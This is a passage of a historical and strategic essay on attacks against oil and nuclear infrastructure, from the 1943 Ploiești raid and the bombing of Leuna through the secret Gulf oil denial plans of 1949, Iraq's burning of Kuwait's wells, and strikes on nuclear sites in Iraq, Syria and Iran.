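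American planners then proposed a single large raid at very low altitude, named Tidal Wave. On 1 August 1943, 178 bombers left Benghazi in Libya for a flight of about a thousand miles across the Mediterranean and the Balkans. The force lost 30 percent of its aircraft that day. History of War's *Operation Tidalwave, the low level attack on Ploesti, 1 August 1943*, which takes its figures from the American official history, gives the losses as 54 aircraft, 41 of them in action, and 532 airmen killed, captured, missing or interned.

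The bombers knocked out 42 percent of Ploiești's refining capacity and 40 percent of its cracking capacity (cracking breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline). Cracking stayed below its earlier level for four to six months. Refining recovered much faster than the Americans had expected, because the refineries had spare capacity before the raid.

Suppose the refineries had been using 70 percent of their capacity. Losing 42 percent of capacity would have cut output from 70 to 58 percent of the original capacity, a fall of about 17 percent. If they had been using only 58 percent, the raid would not have reduced output, provided they could send the crude to the surviving equipment. An attacker who measures success by the share of the plant destroyed will therefore overestimate the fuel lost.

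Some of the refineries lost all their production and still recovered within months. Miller writes in *Operation Tidalwave, the Low-level bombing of the Ploesti Oil Refineries* that three refineries stopped producing entirely. The largest target, Astra Română, was back to full output within a few months, and Concordia Vega, another major refinery, was by the middle of September. The British chiefs in 1940 had counted on at least nine months for a refinery that was "effectively destroyed". Perhaps none of these plants was damaged that badly, but then 178 bombers had failed to do at Ploiești what the 1940 plan had expected of a few squadrons.

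The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that the raid had only limited effects. Deliveries kept rising until April 1944, when the bombers returned. The 1944 raids and Allied mines in the Danube reduced deliveries substantially. In August the Soviet army occupied Romania, and Germany lost the oil altogether.

### Germany's synthetic fuel plants

Germany made most of its fuel from coal. Thirteen synthetic fuel plants, supplemented slightly by three newer ones, were its main source of liquid fuel and its only source of aviation gasoline. The Allies began to attack them seriously in May 1944, after American long-range fighters had worn down the German air force. American bombers struck on 12 and 28 May, and the main campaign followed the Normandy landings in June. By July the Allies had hit every major plant.

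The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that total synthetic fuel output fell from more than 300,000 tons a month when the attacks began to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. The plants' output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote to Hitler on 30 June that losses of aviation gasoline had reached up to 90 percent by 22 June, and that only rapid repairs had recovered some of the loss. Output rose a little in November and December.

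Leuna, near Merseburg, was the largest of the synthetic plants. Allied inspectors arrived in April 1945, and their report, now in the Fischer-Tropsch Archive, called it the biggest heavy chemical plant in Germany. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell*, it had at least 1,700 heavy anti-aircraft guns around it by mid-1944, and a smoke screen hid it well. The table below shows what happened at Leuna during the first eight months of attacks, using the dates in the American survey.

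| Attacks on Leuna | When production resumed | Output reached before the next shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | Partly, after about 10 days | Not stated |
| 28 May | Partly, on 3 June | 75 percent of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | After 2 days | 53 percent on 19 July |
| 20 July | After 3 days | 35 percent by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, 24 August, three in September, 7 October | On 14 October | 28 percent by 20 November, despite a small raid on 2 November |
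| Six more heavy attacks in November and December | Not stated | 15 percent in January 1945, held until nearly the end of the war |

Even after the fourth attack, the repair crews got part of the plant running again within days, but the level they could reach fell. This was partly because they had less time: more than a month before the first July attacks, but only a week before those of 28 and 29 July. Accumulated damage must also have contributed, because in the autumn they again had about five weeks but reached only 28 percent, compared with 75 percent in the early summer.

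Over the whole period, Leuna's output averaged 9 percent of capacity. The Allies attacked the plant 22 times in about a year, flying 6,552 bomber sorties (flights by single aircraft) and dropping 18,328 tons of bombs. Many of the bombs landed far from the plant. Across the war, only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, and accuracy at Leuna was even worse because crews often had to attack in bad weather.

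The Baku estimate looks very optimistic against these figures. A Blenheim carried about half a ton of bombs, so three squadrons of twelve could have dropped about 18 tons per raid. They would have needed roughly a thousand raids to match the weight dropped on Leuna. Even the enlarged plan's 1,000 tons, for three refining centers, was about one eighteenth of Leuna's total.

Still, Baku in 1940 might have been an easier target than Leuna in 1944, since it had far fewer guns and held large stocks of oil that could burn. *Too Little Too Late*, a study of Germany's failure to bomb Soviet oil in August 1942, concludes that Hitler missed "a golden opportunity" to hurt the Soviet economy and war effort. The planners of 1940 may therefore have been right about how exposed Soviet oil was and wrong mainly about what a few dozen early bombers could do.

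### Repair and repeated attack

*The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical* (2012), a blog that reprints part of a report on the oil plants, attributes the lost production at Leuna and at Ludwigshafen, another large chemical works, to repeated bombing. Most raids stopped a plant only temporarily because workers could repair the damage, but the bombers returned once it was running again. The repairs did not need excessive material, but they put a heavy strain on manpower.

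A simple calculation shows why the timing matters so much. Suppose a plant takes r days to restart after each attack and then runs at a fraction f of its capacity until the next one, and the attacks come n days apart. As long as n is at least r, average output is

f(1 − r/n)

With r = 6 and f = 0.5, an attack every 40 days leaves the plant averaging about 43 percent of capacity. An attack every 12 days lowers the average to 25 percent, and an attack every 6 days keeps the plant shut. Attacking more often than that mostly wastes bombs on a plant that isn't producing. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula ignores accumulated damage, which lowered f at Leuna over time. But it shows how bombers could cut the plant's output by nine tenths without destroying it.

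German ball-bearing factories had recovered in 1943 largely because the bombers did not return soon enough. About half of Germany's bearings came from around Schweinfurt. An American raid on 17 August cut production there to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. In a second raid on 14 October, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers, and they stayed away for four months. Meanwhile, German industry drew on its stocks, redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings, and moved production elsewhere. Machine tools had survived much better than the buildings. By the autumn of 1944, production was back to its level before the raids, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

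Aircraft makers dispersed even more successfully. After the heaviest raids on their factories, in February 1944, a special staff split production into small units that were hard to find and hit. The German air force accepted more aircraft in March than it had in January.

Fuel plants were hard to disperse because a synthetic oil plant is a large, connected complex, and splitting it up means building new plants. Hitler's government gave Edmund Geilenberg overriding priority for men and materials, and he put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and underground construction. The dispersed and underground plants were still unfinished when the war ended. In the meantime, his crews could only repair the old plants, whose locations Allied bombers already knew. The survey quotes a saying attributed to the workers: "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers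 will come again."

Ukraine has also had to contend with repair crews in its strikes on Russian refineries. A state that wants to coerce a rival by threatening such a plant therefore needs more than a credible threat of one successful raid. The rival has to believe that the state will attack again every couple of weeks for as long as the dispute lasts, and that it can bear the losses.

### Photographs and decoded messages

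To time the next raid, the Allies had to know how far repairs had gone. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed the plants before and after attacks, and interpreters looked for burned-out tanks, filled craters and smoke from working chimneys. Photographs taken days apart could show that a plant was returning to operation.

They were less useful for judging what the damage meant. American Air Museum's *Operation Tidal Wave* reproduces a refinery-by-refinery damage report on Ploiești dated 5 August 1943, four days after the raid. At Concordia Vega the damage was almost entirely to tanks, including six large ones that probably held 5,000 tons each. The Lumina refinery was untouched apart from a bomb in its railway sidings. The count was careful, but counting tanks from the air could not show that the refineries had been running below capacity, which was why production recovered so fast.

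British codebreakers, who were reading many of the German armed forces' radio messages, could supply some of the missing information. Within days of the first raids on synthetic fuel plants in May 1944, they learned that the German air force was moving anti-aircraft guns from aircraft factories to fuel plants. From a message sent in early June, they learned that Allied attacks on aviation fuel production had forced the air force to draw on the high command's reserves. Within a month, therefore, Allied commanders knew that the raids were affecting the users of the fuel as well as the plants. This was a strong argument for continuing the raids when bombers were also needed for the invasion of France.

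Decoded messages were also incomplete. Factories inside Germany could use telephone lines, which the codebreakers could not intercept, so a plant's restart date might never be sent by radio. The messages were most useful when combined with photographs, because photographs showed the state of a particular plant and messages showed the state of the country's supply. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the timing of the raids on Leuna. The British and American governments kept the codebreaking secret until the 1970s, so the published survey of 1945 could not have discussed it openly.

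### What the American survey can and cannot show

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey was based on better evidence than most wartime claims about bombing. Its staff inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, obtained almost complete records of the oil industry, and seized letters Speer had written during the crisis. They also questioned surviving German leaders, whose testimony calls for more caution. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told them, "The more I have been asked about these things, the clearer they become."

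The investigators could not visit targets in Soviet-controlled territory, which by then included Ploiești, so the account of Romania rests on less evidence than the account of Leuna. American and British specialists reached Leuna in April and May 1945, and the attack-by-attack account of its output is based on plant records and interviews with its officials.

It is harder to separate the effect of the bombing from the other causes of Germany's fuel shortage. Romanian and Hungarian oil had provided about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943, and Soviet troops took the Romanian part in August 1944, during the bombing campaign. German armies were also losing vehicles, railways were failing, and fighting on several fronts was using up stocks. From May 1944 onward, consumption exceeded production, and within six months the reserves were nearly gone. Bombing had a large share in that, but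 the survey's evidence is not enough to establish exactly how large.

The evidence that bombing cut Germany's fuel output is strongest for aviation gasoline. It came only from the synthetic plants, which Germany still held in September 1944, when output had fallen to 5,000 tons, so the ground war can hardly explain the collapse. The German air force cut the running-in time for new engines from two hours to half an hour and reduced pilot training further. The Air University History Office's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* links the training cuts to the bombing.

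The same raids also reduced supplies of nitrogen and rubber. The synthetic oil plants supplied most of Germany's nitrogen, which went into explosives and fertilizer, and monthly output fell from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. Munitions makers eventually had to fill shells partly with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped producing because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna. By following these connections, the investigators could link some of the shortages to particular plants.

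The effect of bombing on tank fuel is less clear. In February and March 1945, the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet bridgehead at Baranów on the Vistula, in Poland. The tanks ran out of gasoline, and the Soviet army overran them. The survey lists this among the results of the attack on oil. However, most Romanian and Hungarian oil products had gone directly to the German forces in the east, according to figures and testimony from a Leuna executive in the Fischer-Tropsch Archive's *German Oil Production*. The Soviet capture of Romania six months earlier may therefore have contributed as much to the tanks' fuel shortage as the American bombing of Leuna.

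## Gulf oil: the secret denial plan of 1949 and Iraq's public threat of 1990

After the Second World War, American military planners doubted that domestic oil would be enough for another such war. Rosenberg (1976), in *The U.S. Navy and the Problem of Oil in a Future War*, dates their concern with safeguarding Persian Gulf supplies to the autumn of 1945. By 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, had concluded that the Allies could not expect to hold Middle Eastern oil against a determined Soviet attack and should prepare to destroy it.

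The National Security Council's *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948), a staff paper for the body that advises the president on foreign and military policy, sets out the reasoning. Crews already on site with explosives could destroy the refineries, tanks and loading docks within a few hours, but plugging the wells with concrete would take 30 to 60 days. The staff thought destroying these surface facilities would be enough to stop Soviet forces from using the oil. They also wanted the wells plugged because an enemy driven out later might set fire to them and drain the reserves.

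President Truman approved a revised policy, NSC 26/2, in January 1949. It allowed demolition only as a last resort and left the plugging of oil wells for further study.

### Oil company staff as demolition crews

The plan relied on the companies that ran the fields. The largest in Saudi Arabia was Aramco, a partnership of four American oil companies. Its employees knew the equipment and were already on site, and the planners wanted them to store explosives in quantities that would not arouse suspicion.

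For *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* (1996), the newspaper article that revealed the plan, Everly and Crumpley interviewed several people who had worked on it. Parker Hart, the American consul general at Dhahran, recalled that technicians from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) buried perhaps a few crates of explosives in the desert, then realized they could never hide large amounts from the Bedouin. L.T. Weathers, who coordinated the plan for Aramco, remembered plenty of explosives. The National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953) supports Weathers, because it records that three oil field magazines by then held enough explosives to demolish the Saudi producing areas and refinery. Hart left Dhahran in August 1951, so he may have missed the later deliveries.

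In 1951 the United States took responsibility for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, and Britain took Iran and Iraq. American planners wanted to destroy selected equipment so that an enemy could neither use nor repair the facilities for 6 to 12 months. The British aimed to destroy the facilities completely, using airborne demolition squads or bombing. They made no allowance for restoring the plants after the war because they expected the enemy to destroy whatever remained before leaving.

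Aramco estimated that it would need two days, one to instruct the crews and one to carry out the demolition. But none of the four companies would accept responsibility for it. They feared losing their concessions and doubted that ordinary contracts let them order employees to blow things up. So officials planned to ask the staff to volunteer as individuals once the order came. They also drafted letters to make clear that the two governments were requisitioning the property and that the companies were not destroying it themselves. The companies were thinking about compensation, and Gulf Oil liked the phrase "requisitioned for destruction" because of a wartime precedent in the Philippines.

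Early in 1952, Aramco refused to continue surface demolition planning in Saudi Arabia unless the Saudi government knew and agreed. It later asked the Americans to remove the explosives, but the Americans left them in place because moving them seemed more likely to reveal the secret.

By August 1953, according to the National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), the State Department could no longer assume that the plans were current or that Aramco still had trained people to carry them out. A year earlier, American officials had boasted that no oil denial plans made before a war had been so perfected. The technical plans may well have been excellent, but secrecy prevented the companies from forming and training the crews in advance.

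### Radioactive pellets and nuclear bombs

The National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (NSC 26/2, 1948) included an instruction to study "radiological measures". These would have spread radioactive material over the oil fields, leaving the equipment intact but the area too dangerous to work in. American scientists began testing such weapons in Utah in October 1949. According to Everly and Crumpley, the scientists could not move the material without irradiating its handlers, and wind scattered it unevenly. Officials eventually rejected the idea as impractical for the desert.

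The nuclear option came from Britain's difficulties in Iran. After Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, the British staff who were to help demolish the Abadan refinery had to leave. Landing army engineers there would have required a substantial operation, and Britain had no troops to spare, so the job passed to the air force. British officials expected an air attack to kill many people and asked Washington to accept joint responsibility. The Americans answered that a formal agreement was unnecessary. The British noted in 1952 that the two governments might even have to decide whether to bomb Abadan while Iran was neutral.

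Some British officers considered nuclear weapons for this task. History News Network's *U.S., Britain Developed Plans to Disable or Destroy Middle Eastern Oil Facilities* describes the bombs as an option for Iran and Iraq until ground demolition with conventional explosives became possible. By the time of a meeting apparently held in 1956, Britain's Chiefs of Staff Committee thought ground demolition in Iran increasingly likely because American staff and influence there had grown. Officers took the nuclear option seriously as a stopgap, but their discussions did not amount to a government decision to use it.

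American policy moved from relying on company volunteers toward using the armed forces. The National Security Council's *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957), known as NSC 5714, put more weight on protecting the fields and conserving their oil. According to a State Department summary, covert denial by civilian agencies had proved impracticable, which left direct military action. The former officials whom Everly and Crumpley interviewed believed the whole plan had ended in the early 1950s. Documents that came to light later show that a version of it lasted at least into the Kennedy administration, according to *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded, Documents Show* (2016), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records.

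### Keeping the secret from friends

The planners worried more about Arab and Iranian governments learning of the plan than about Moscow doing so. Britain had announced that it would defend the Middle East, and its officials wrote in 1952 that Arab countries would not cooperate if they knew of plans that assumed they would be overrun. According to a State Department analysis of November 1950, which Everly and Crumpley quote, the United States would have to work after the war with "the peoples we plan to abandon in war."

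The American staff had also conceded in 1948 that their country had no right under international law to enter a friendly state in peacetime and destroy its resources without consent. They left the secretary of state to decide whether to tell the Saudi king about the plan. The National Security Archive's *British Plans Envisioned Using Nuclear Weapons as an Option in Iran* concludes that regional allies apparently never heard of it. Hart, however, suspected that someone had told the Saudis.

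Host governments could also have blocked the demolition. The Iraq Petroleum Company reminded British planners that in the last war it had put off some demolition tasks until the enemy was close. Iraqi authorities then posted guards on the installations and kept British staff under surveillance, so nobody could carry the tasks out. Delay had also ruined the demolition at Palembang, even though the colonial government had ordered it. Crews in the Gulf might have had to act against the local government's wishes and without troops to protect them.

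### Why the plan could not deter

The 1949 plan could not deter a Soviet invasion, because nobody intended to tell Moscow about it, but it could still have denied the oil to an invading army.

Soviet leaders may have guessed that the plan existed. Their own engineers had wrecked the oil wells at Maikop, in the Caucasus, before the Germans arrived in 1942. They also had a spy, Donald Maclean, in the British Foreign Office until May 1951, though there is no evidence that he reported this plan. But the planners could not count on Soviet leaders having guessed. A private warning to Moscow would have carried the same risk as a public one, since Soviet diplomats could have passed it on to every Arab government, much as Germany had published the captured papers on Baku.

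An open threat probably would not have deterred a Soviet invasion anyway. In the National Security Council's 1953 draft policy, *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War*, planners judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union could use the region's oil for operations elsewhere. The wells would therefore have had little value to the Soviets except as a source of local fuel for the invading army. If they had invaded to deprive the West of oil, they would even have welcomed the demolition, at least in the short run.

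Some American officials preferred to defend the approaches to the Gulf. In December 1950, George McGhee, the assistant secretary of state for the region, proposed bringing Greece and Turkey into NATO because a Soviet army would have to pass through or around Turkey. Such a defense was deterrence by denial in the ordinary sense, and the allies could announce it without offending the countries they meant to protect.

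### Iraq's threat to burn Kuwait

In 1991 Iraqi forces retreating from Kuwait set fire to the oil wells they were about to lose. The American staff had feared in 1948 that a retreating occupier would do this. Iraq had publicly threatened to do it months before the fires.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the United Nations (UN) imposed a trade embargo four days later. On 23 September, Saddam Hussein's government warned that it would attack the region's oil fields and Israel if the embargo strangled the Iraqi people. For the Saudi fields, this was a strike threat. It was closer to compellence than to deterrence because the embargo was already in force. As American troops gathered in Saudi Arabia, Saddam also warned that Kuwait would burn if anyone tried to drive him out by force.

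Iraqi engineers began laying charges at Kuwaiti wells early in the occupation, and in December they tested some on a few wells. The exiled Kuwaiti government knew about the mining, and foreign governments took it seriously. In November, King Hussein of Jordan told a climate conference in Geneva that burning wells could cause an environmental disaster. Iraq had the access, explosives and publicity that the American planners of 1949 had struggled to combine. It also had less reason to hesitate than most states planning such demolitions, because the oil was not its own.

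The coalition attacked anyway, beginning with air strikes on 17 January 1991. Its governments wanted to get Iraq out of Kuwait and away from the Saudi border, and to show that one state could not just annex another. Iraq could not prevent any of this by burning the wells. By the governments' estimate, G already exceeded C in the demolition inequality, so they would have attacked even if they had been certain of the fires.

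The embargo weakened the threat further because it had already taken Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil off the market. Saudi Arabia and other producers had made up most of the shortfall by the end of 1990, so oil-importing countries had little current supply to lose. Kuwait's exiled rulers stood to lose far more, but Iraq's assurance that it would spare the wells was worthless to them, because accepting it meant leaving the wells under Iraqi control.

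The smoke was the part of the threat most likely to worry outsiders. A few scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, feared that it might rise high enough to cool distant regions and damage harvests. American government studies predicted mainly regional effects, and they proved more accurate once the fires began. If Washington had believed the gloomier forecasts, the threat would have given it a serious reason not to attack.

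### The American warning

On 9 January 1991, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and handed him a letter from President Bush to Saddam. Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for such acts. Aziz read the letter and refused to take it. The White House published it a few days later.

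Bush was more specific in National Security Directive 54, a secret order he signed on 15 January. It made replacing Iraq's leadership an explicit American aim if Iraq used unconventional weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Baker later wrote that he had told Aziz something similar about chemical and biological weapons. But the threat to remove Saddam if he destroyed the oil fields, the penalty most likely to frighten him, stayed secret, so it could not deter him any more than NSC 26/2 could deter Stalin.

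Even a clearer warning would have had to overcome a difficulty that the war itself created. Let L₁ be the loss Iraq expected if it burned the wells, L₀ the loss it expected if it spared them, and W the benefit of burning them. Burning was worthwhile if

W > L₁ − L₀

By late February, coalition aircraft had been bombing Iraq for five weeks and a ground attack was imminent. Saddam could expect terrible losses whatever he did with the wells, so L₀ was nearly as large as L₁. W had also grown, because smoke might hide Iraqi troops from aircraft and Iraq had no reason to preserve the wells for itself if it was going to lose Kuwait. Revenge may also have mattered.

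Iraqi troops set some oil facilities on fire in January and blew up most of the wells in the second half of February, around the start of the ground war on the 24th. The coalition stopped fighting four days later and left Saddam in power. Carrying out the threat would have meant marching on Baghdad, which went beyond the UN mandate to liberate Kuwait and would not have put out the fires. The threat had failed the threatener's test, whether qB exceeds K, in advance, and Saddam may have judged that it would.

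Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, and people often credit the same letter. It may have helped, but it did not stop Iraq from destroying the wells, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting it here. Chemical attacks on American troops would have given Washington a much stronger reason to remove Saddam than destroying the wells did, and he may also have feared nuclear retaliation.

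### Putting out the fires

Everly and Crumpley write that the Iraqi army torched 750 wells, but that figure is probably closer to the total number damaged. According to other counts, a little over 600 wells were burning, dozens more were gushing oil, and others were damaged. Iraqi forces also wrecked many of the centers that collect and separate the oil, and damaged the refineries.

Estimates of the oil lost usually fall between 1 and 1.5 billion barrels. Kuwait produced about 1.8 million barrels a day in 1989, so the loss equaled roughly one and a half to two and a quarter years of output, but only one or two percent of the country's reserves.

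Early forecasts for putting out the fires ranged from two to five years. Firefighters finished in about eight months, capping the last burning well on 6 November 1991. Production took longer to recover because the collecting centers and export facilities also needed rebuilding. Output averaged about 200,000 barrels a day in 1991 and 1.1 million in 1992, and by 1993 it was slightly above the 1989 level. Unlike the managers at Leuna, Kuwait had money, foreign contractors and no enemy returning to bomb the repairs.

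A UN commission awarded Kuwait's state oil company about $14.7 billion for production and sales lost because of the fires, and Iraq made the last payment in January 2022. Saddam probably gave little weight to the prospect of such a bill in February 1991.

### Southern Iraq in 2003

The American and British commanders preparing to invade Iraq in 2003 assumed Saddam might burn his own oil fields. They planned to capture the southern ones, above all Rumaila near the Kuwaiti border, before he could. After reports that Iraqis had begun to set wells on fire, the commanders moved the ground attack up to the evening of 20 March, ahead of the main bombing campaign. Other forces seized the export terminals in the Gulf that night.

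Seven to nine wells were set on fire, depending on the account, out of many hundreds in the southern fields. Firefighters put out the fires within about a month. Japan's similar attempt at Palembang had only half succeeded.

It is unclear how much of the success came from speed. President George W. Bush, the elder Bush's son, had warned Iraqi soldiers and civilians in a televised speech on 17 March not to destroy the oil wells, and had promised to prosecute war crimes. Like Japan's message to Balikpapan, this warning was meant for the people who would have to set off the charges, but it was better timed than Japan's. The troops found explosives at some of the wells. But Iraqi officials suggested to American researchers after the war that Saddam had expected to survive the invasion and wanted to keep the oil, so he may never have ordered a general demolition.

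After the invading forces captured the fields, looters stripped pumping stations and other equipment the forces had left unguarded, and saboteurs later attacked the pipelines. Iraq had produced about 2.5 million barrels a day shortly before the war, and production took roughly a year to return to near that level.

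## Nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran

In 2003 the United States and Britain could save Iraq's southern oil fields because they were invading the country anyway. A government that fears a rival's nuclear program usually won't invade to stop it, so it must choose between bombing, sabotage, threats and accepting the program. It may also believe that a finished bomb would permanently change the balance of power, which is why strategists who write about rival AI projects turn to these cases most.

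### American deliberations over China

China was working toward its first nuclear test in the early 1960s. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the CIA director that the Chinese program and Cuba were the two issues that most concerned the government's top leaders.

Burr and Richelson (2001) trace what followed through declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. According to a summary by the National Security Archive (2001), where both men were analysts, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing raids and covert paramilitary operations. His aides and CIA officials also discussed preventive military action with senior officials from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's program or accept American action.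 Khrushchev showed no interest, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

A State Department study that October argued for leaving the program alone. It accepted that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its own territory, as the National Security Archive notes. But it concluded that the United States would face no new military restrictions in responding to aggression elsewhere in Asia, and that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the two countries. It expected China to continue fighting border wars and supporting revolutionaries, much as before. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favorably. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) probably gives it too much credit, since Moscow's refusal to cooperate also mattered.

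A follow-up paper in April 1964 concluded that bombing would disable the known facilities for a few years at best. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack but did not rule out striking the sites if war with China broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

The advisers thought a strike would bring a modest benefit (B) and had a doubtful chance of success (q). The chance was lower than they knew, because a raid on the supposed plutonium plant would not have affected the first Chinese bomb. American analysts expected that bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they didn't think was ready.

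Washington never told Beijing to stop or face attack, so nobody can say how China would have responded.

### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought a research reactor, which the French called Osirak, from France in 1976 and put it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq said it was for science, but Israel's government believed it would produce plutonium for weapons. Israel could learn much about the building and the fuel schedule because foreign companies were doing the construction, but Saddam Hussein's intentions were harder to establish. French technicians would be present for years, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would visit.

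Israel first pressed France to change its reactor deal with Iraq. Many historians believe Israel was also behind an explosion that damaged reactor parts in a French warehouse in April 1979. Iranian aircraft bombed the reactor site in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq war, but did little damage.

According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that it had to attack before the reactor began a self-sustaining chain reaction, because destroying it after that could cause a meltdown. France had delivered some fuel in 1980, and Israeli officials expected the reactor to start in the summer or early autumn of 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election on 30 June and feared his opponent would not order the raid.

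A public ultimatum would have been risky for Israel. Iraq could have strengthened its air defenses or fueled the reactor sooner. Once the reactor was fueled, the danger to people in Baghdad from bombing it would have protected the site.

On 7 June eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The Israeli government announced the raid the next day, and Begin declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favor. France never rebuilt the reactor.

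The fuel survived, however. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash program to turn its inspected reactor fuel into a single bomb, but the 1991 war interrupted the program.

### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

According to the older view, Israel prevented Saddam Hussein from getting a nuclear weapon. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 war against Iraq, later thanked the former commander of Israel's air force for making that war easier.

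There are good reasons to doubt this. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for a weapon. If Iraq had tried to do so illegally, it would probably have lost its fuel supply. The raid may also have made Saddam more determined to build one.

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, uranium enrichment. The program was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

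These views conflict less than they seem to. The raid closed one route to a bomb and increased Iraq's effort on another, so the net delay depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. If he would have sought a weapon anyway, the raid may have delayed it by some years. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that no weapons program yet existed weakens that case, though Saddam, having bought such a reactor, might well have started one later.

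The raid also made Iraq's next program harder to find. Coalition planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the 1991 war began, but inspectors later found more than twenty. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iraq is a clear example. Its program ended only because the country lost a war and had to let inspectors dismantle it.

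### Syria, 2007

Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert, apparently with North Korean help, and disguised the building. Israel obtained photographs of the inside in early 2007, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. American intelligence agencies were sure that it was a reactor but had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. Bush preferred to expose the project and demand that Syria dismantle it, keeping military force as a fallback. Olmert thought publicity would give the Syrians time to protect the site, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007.

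This time Israel did not announce the raid, and officially confirmed it only in 2018. Israeli officials reasoned that President Bashar al-Assad would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Assad said that Israel had hit an unused military building, and his government cleared the wreckage and built a new structure on the site. Silence therefore lowered K, the expected cost of retaliation. Israel gave up a public warning to other governments, though most of them could guess what had happened. No evidence has emerged that Syria built a second reactor.

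### Why states attack nuclear programs

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a 2010 statistical study by Fuhrmann and Kreps, looked for a pattern in such decisions. They collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks alone would have provided little data because they are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

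Fuhrmann and Kreps expected governments to attack a country's nuclear sites, or consider it, when they felt highly threatened by the prospect of that country getting the bomb. They used three signs of such a threat: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the weapon, and very different foreign policies. The results supported the theory. The estimated effect of violent conflict was about 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the calculation with the article's data and code and got the same figure. This rules out an arithmetic error, but it doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and coded their cases.

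More surprisingly, they found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. A large K may matter less than expected when B is even larger. B can also be small, as it was in the China case, even though the two countries had fought a war ten years earlier.

The study explains who attacks but cannot show whether threats work. If a government gave up its plans after a quiet warning, there may be no attack to record and no evidence of the warning.

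### Threats and sabotage against Iran

Iran has faced the longest record of threats against its nuclear sites. Its program centers on enrichment, which uses fast-spinning machines called centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons need about 90 percent. Further enrichment takes much less effort at higher levels, so uranium at 60 percent needs little more work to reach weapons grade.

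American and Israeli leaders said for years that they might use force. The clearest threat came in September 2012, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for one bomb. Iran then kept its gas-form stock below that amount, partly by converting some of it to oxide. This is the best evidence that a threat restrained Iran, because the red line was precise and inspectors could measure the stock. But Iran was also under heavy sanctions and had a use for the oxide as reactor fuel. Iran kept installing centrifuges, so the threat may have affected how it pursued its program without making it abandon any part of it.

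The threats also led Iran to build nuclear facilities underground. In November 2026 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that it had done so because of the danger of American and Israeli attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Eslami has an interest in presenting the sites as defensive, but his explanation is plausible for the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies inside a mountain.

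Stuxnet was a covert alternative. This malicious software, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally acknowledged it. Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the time of the attack. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to two years, and Iran's output of low-enriched uranium kept rising.

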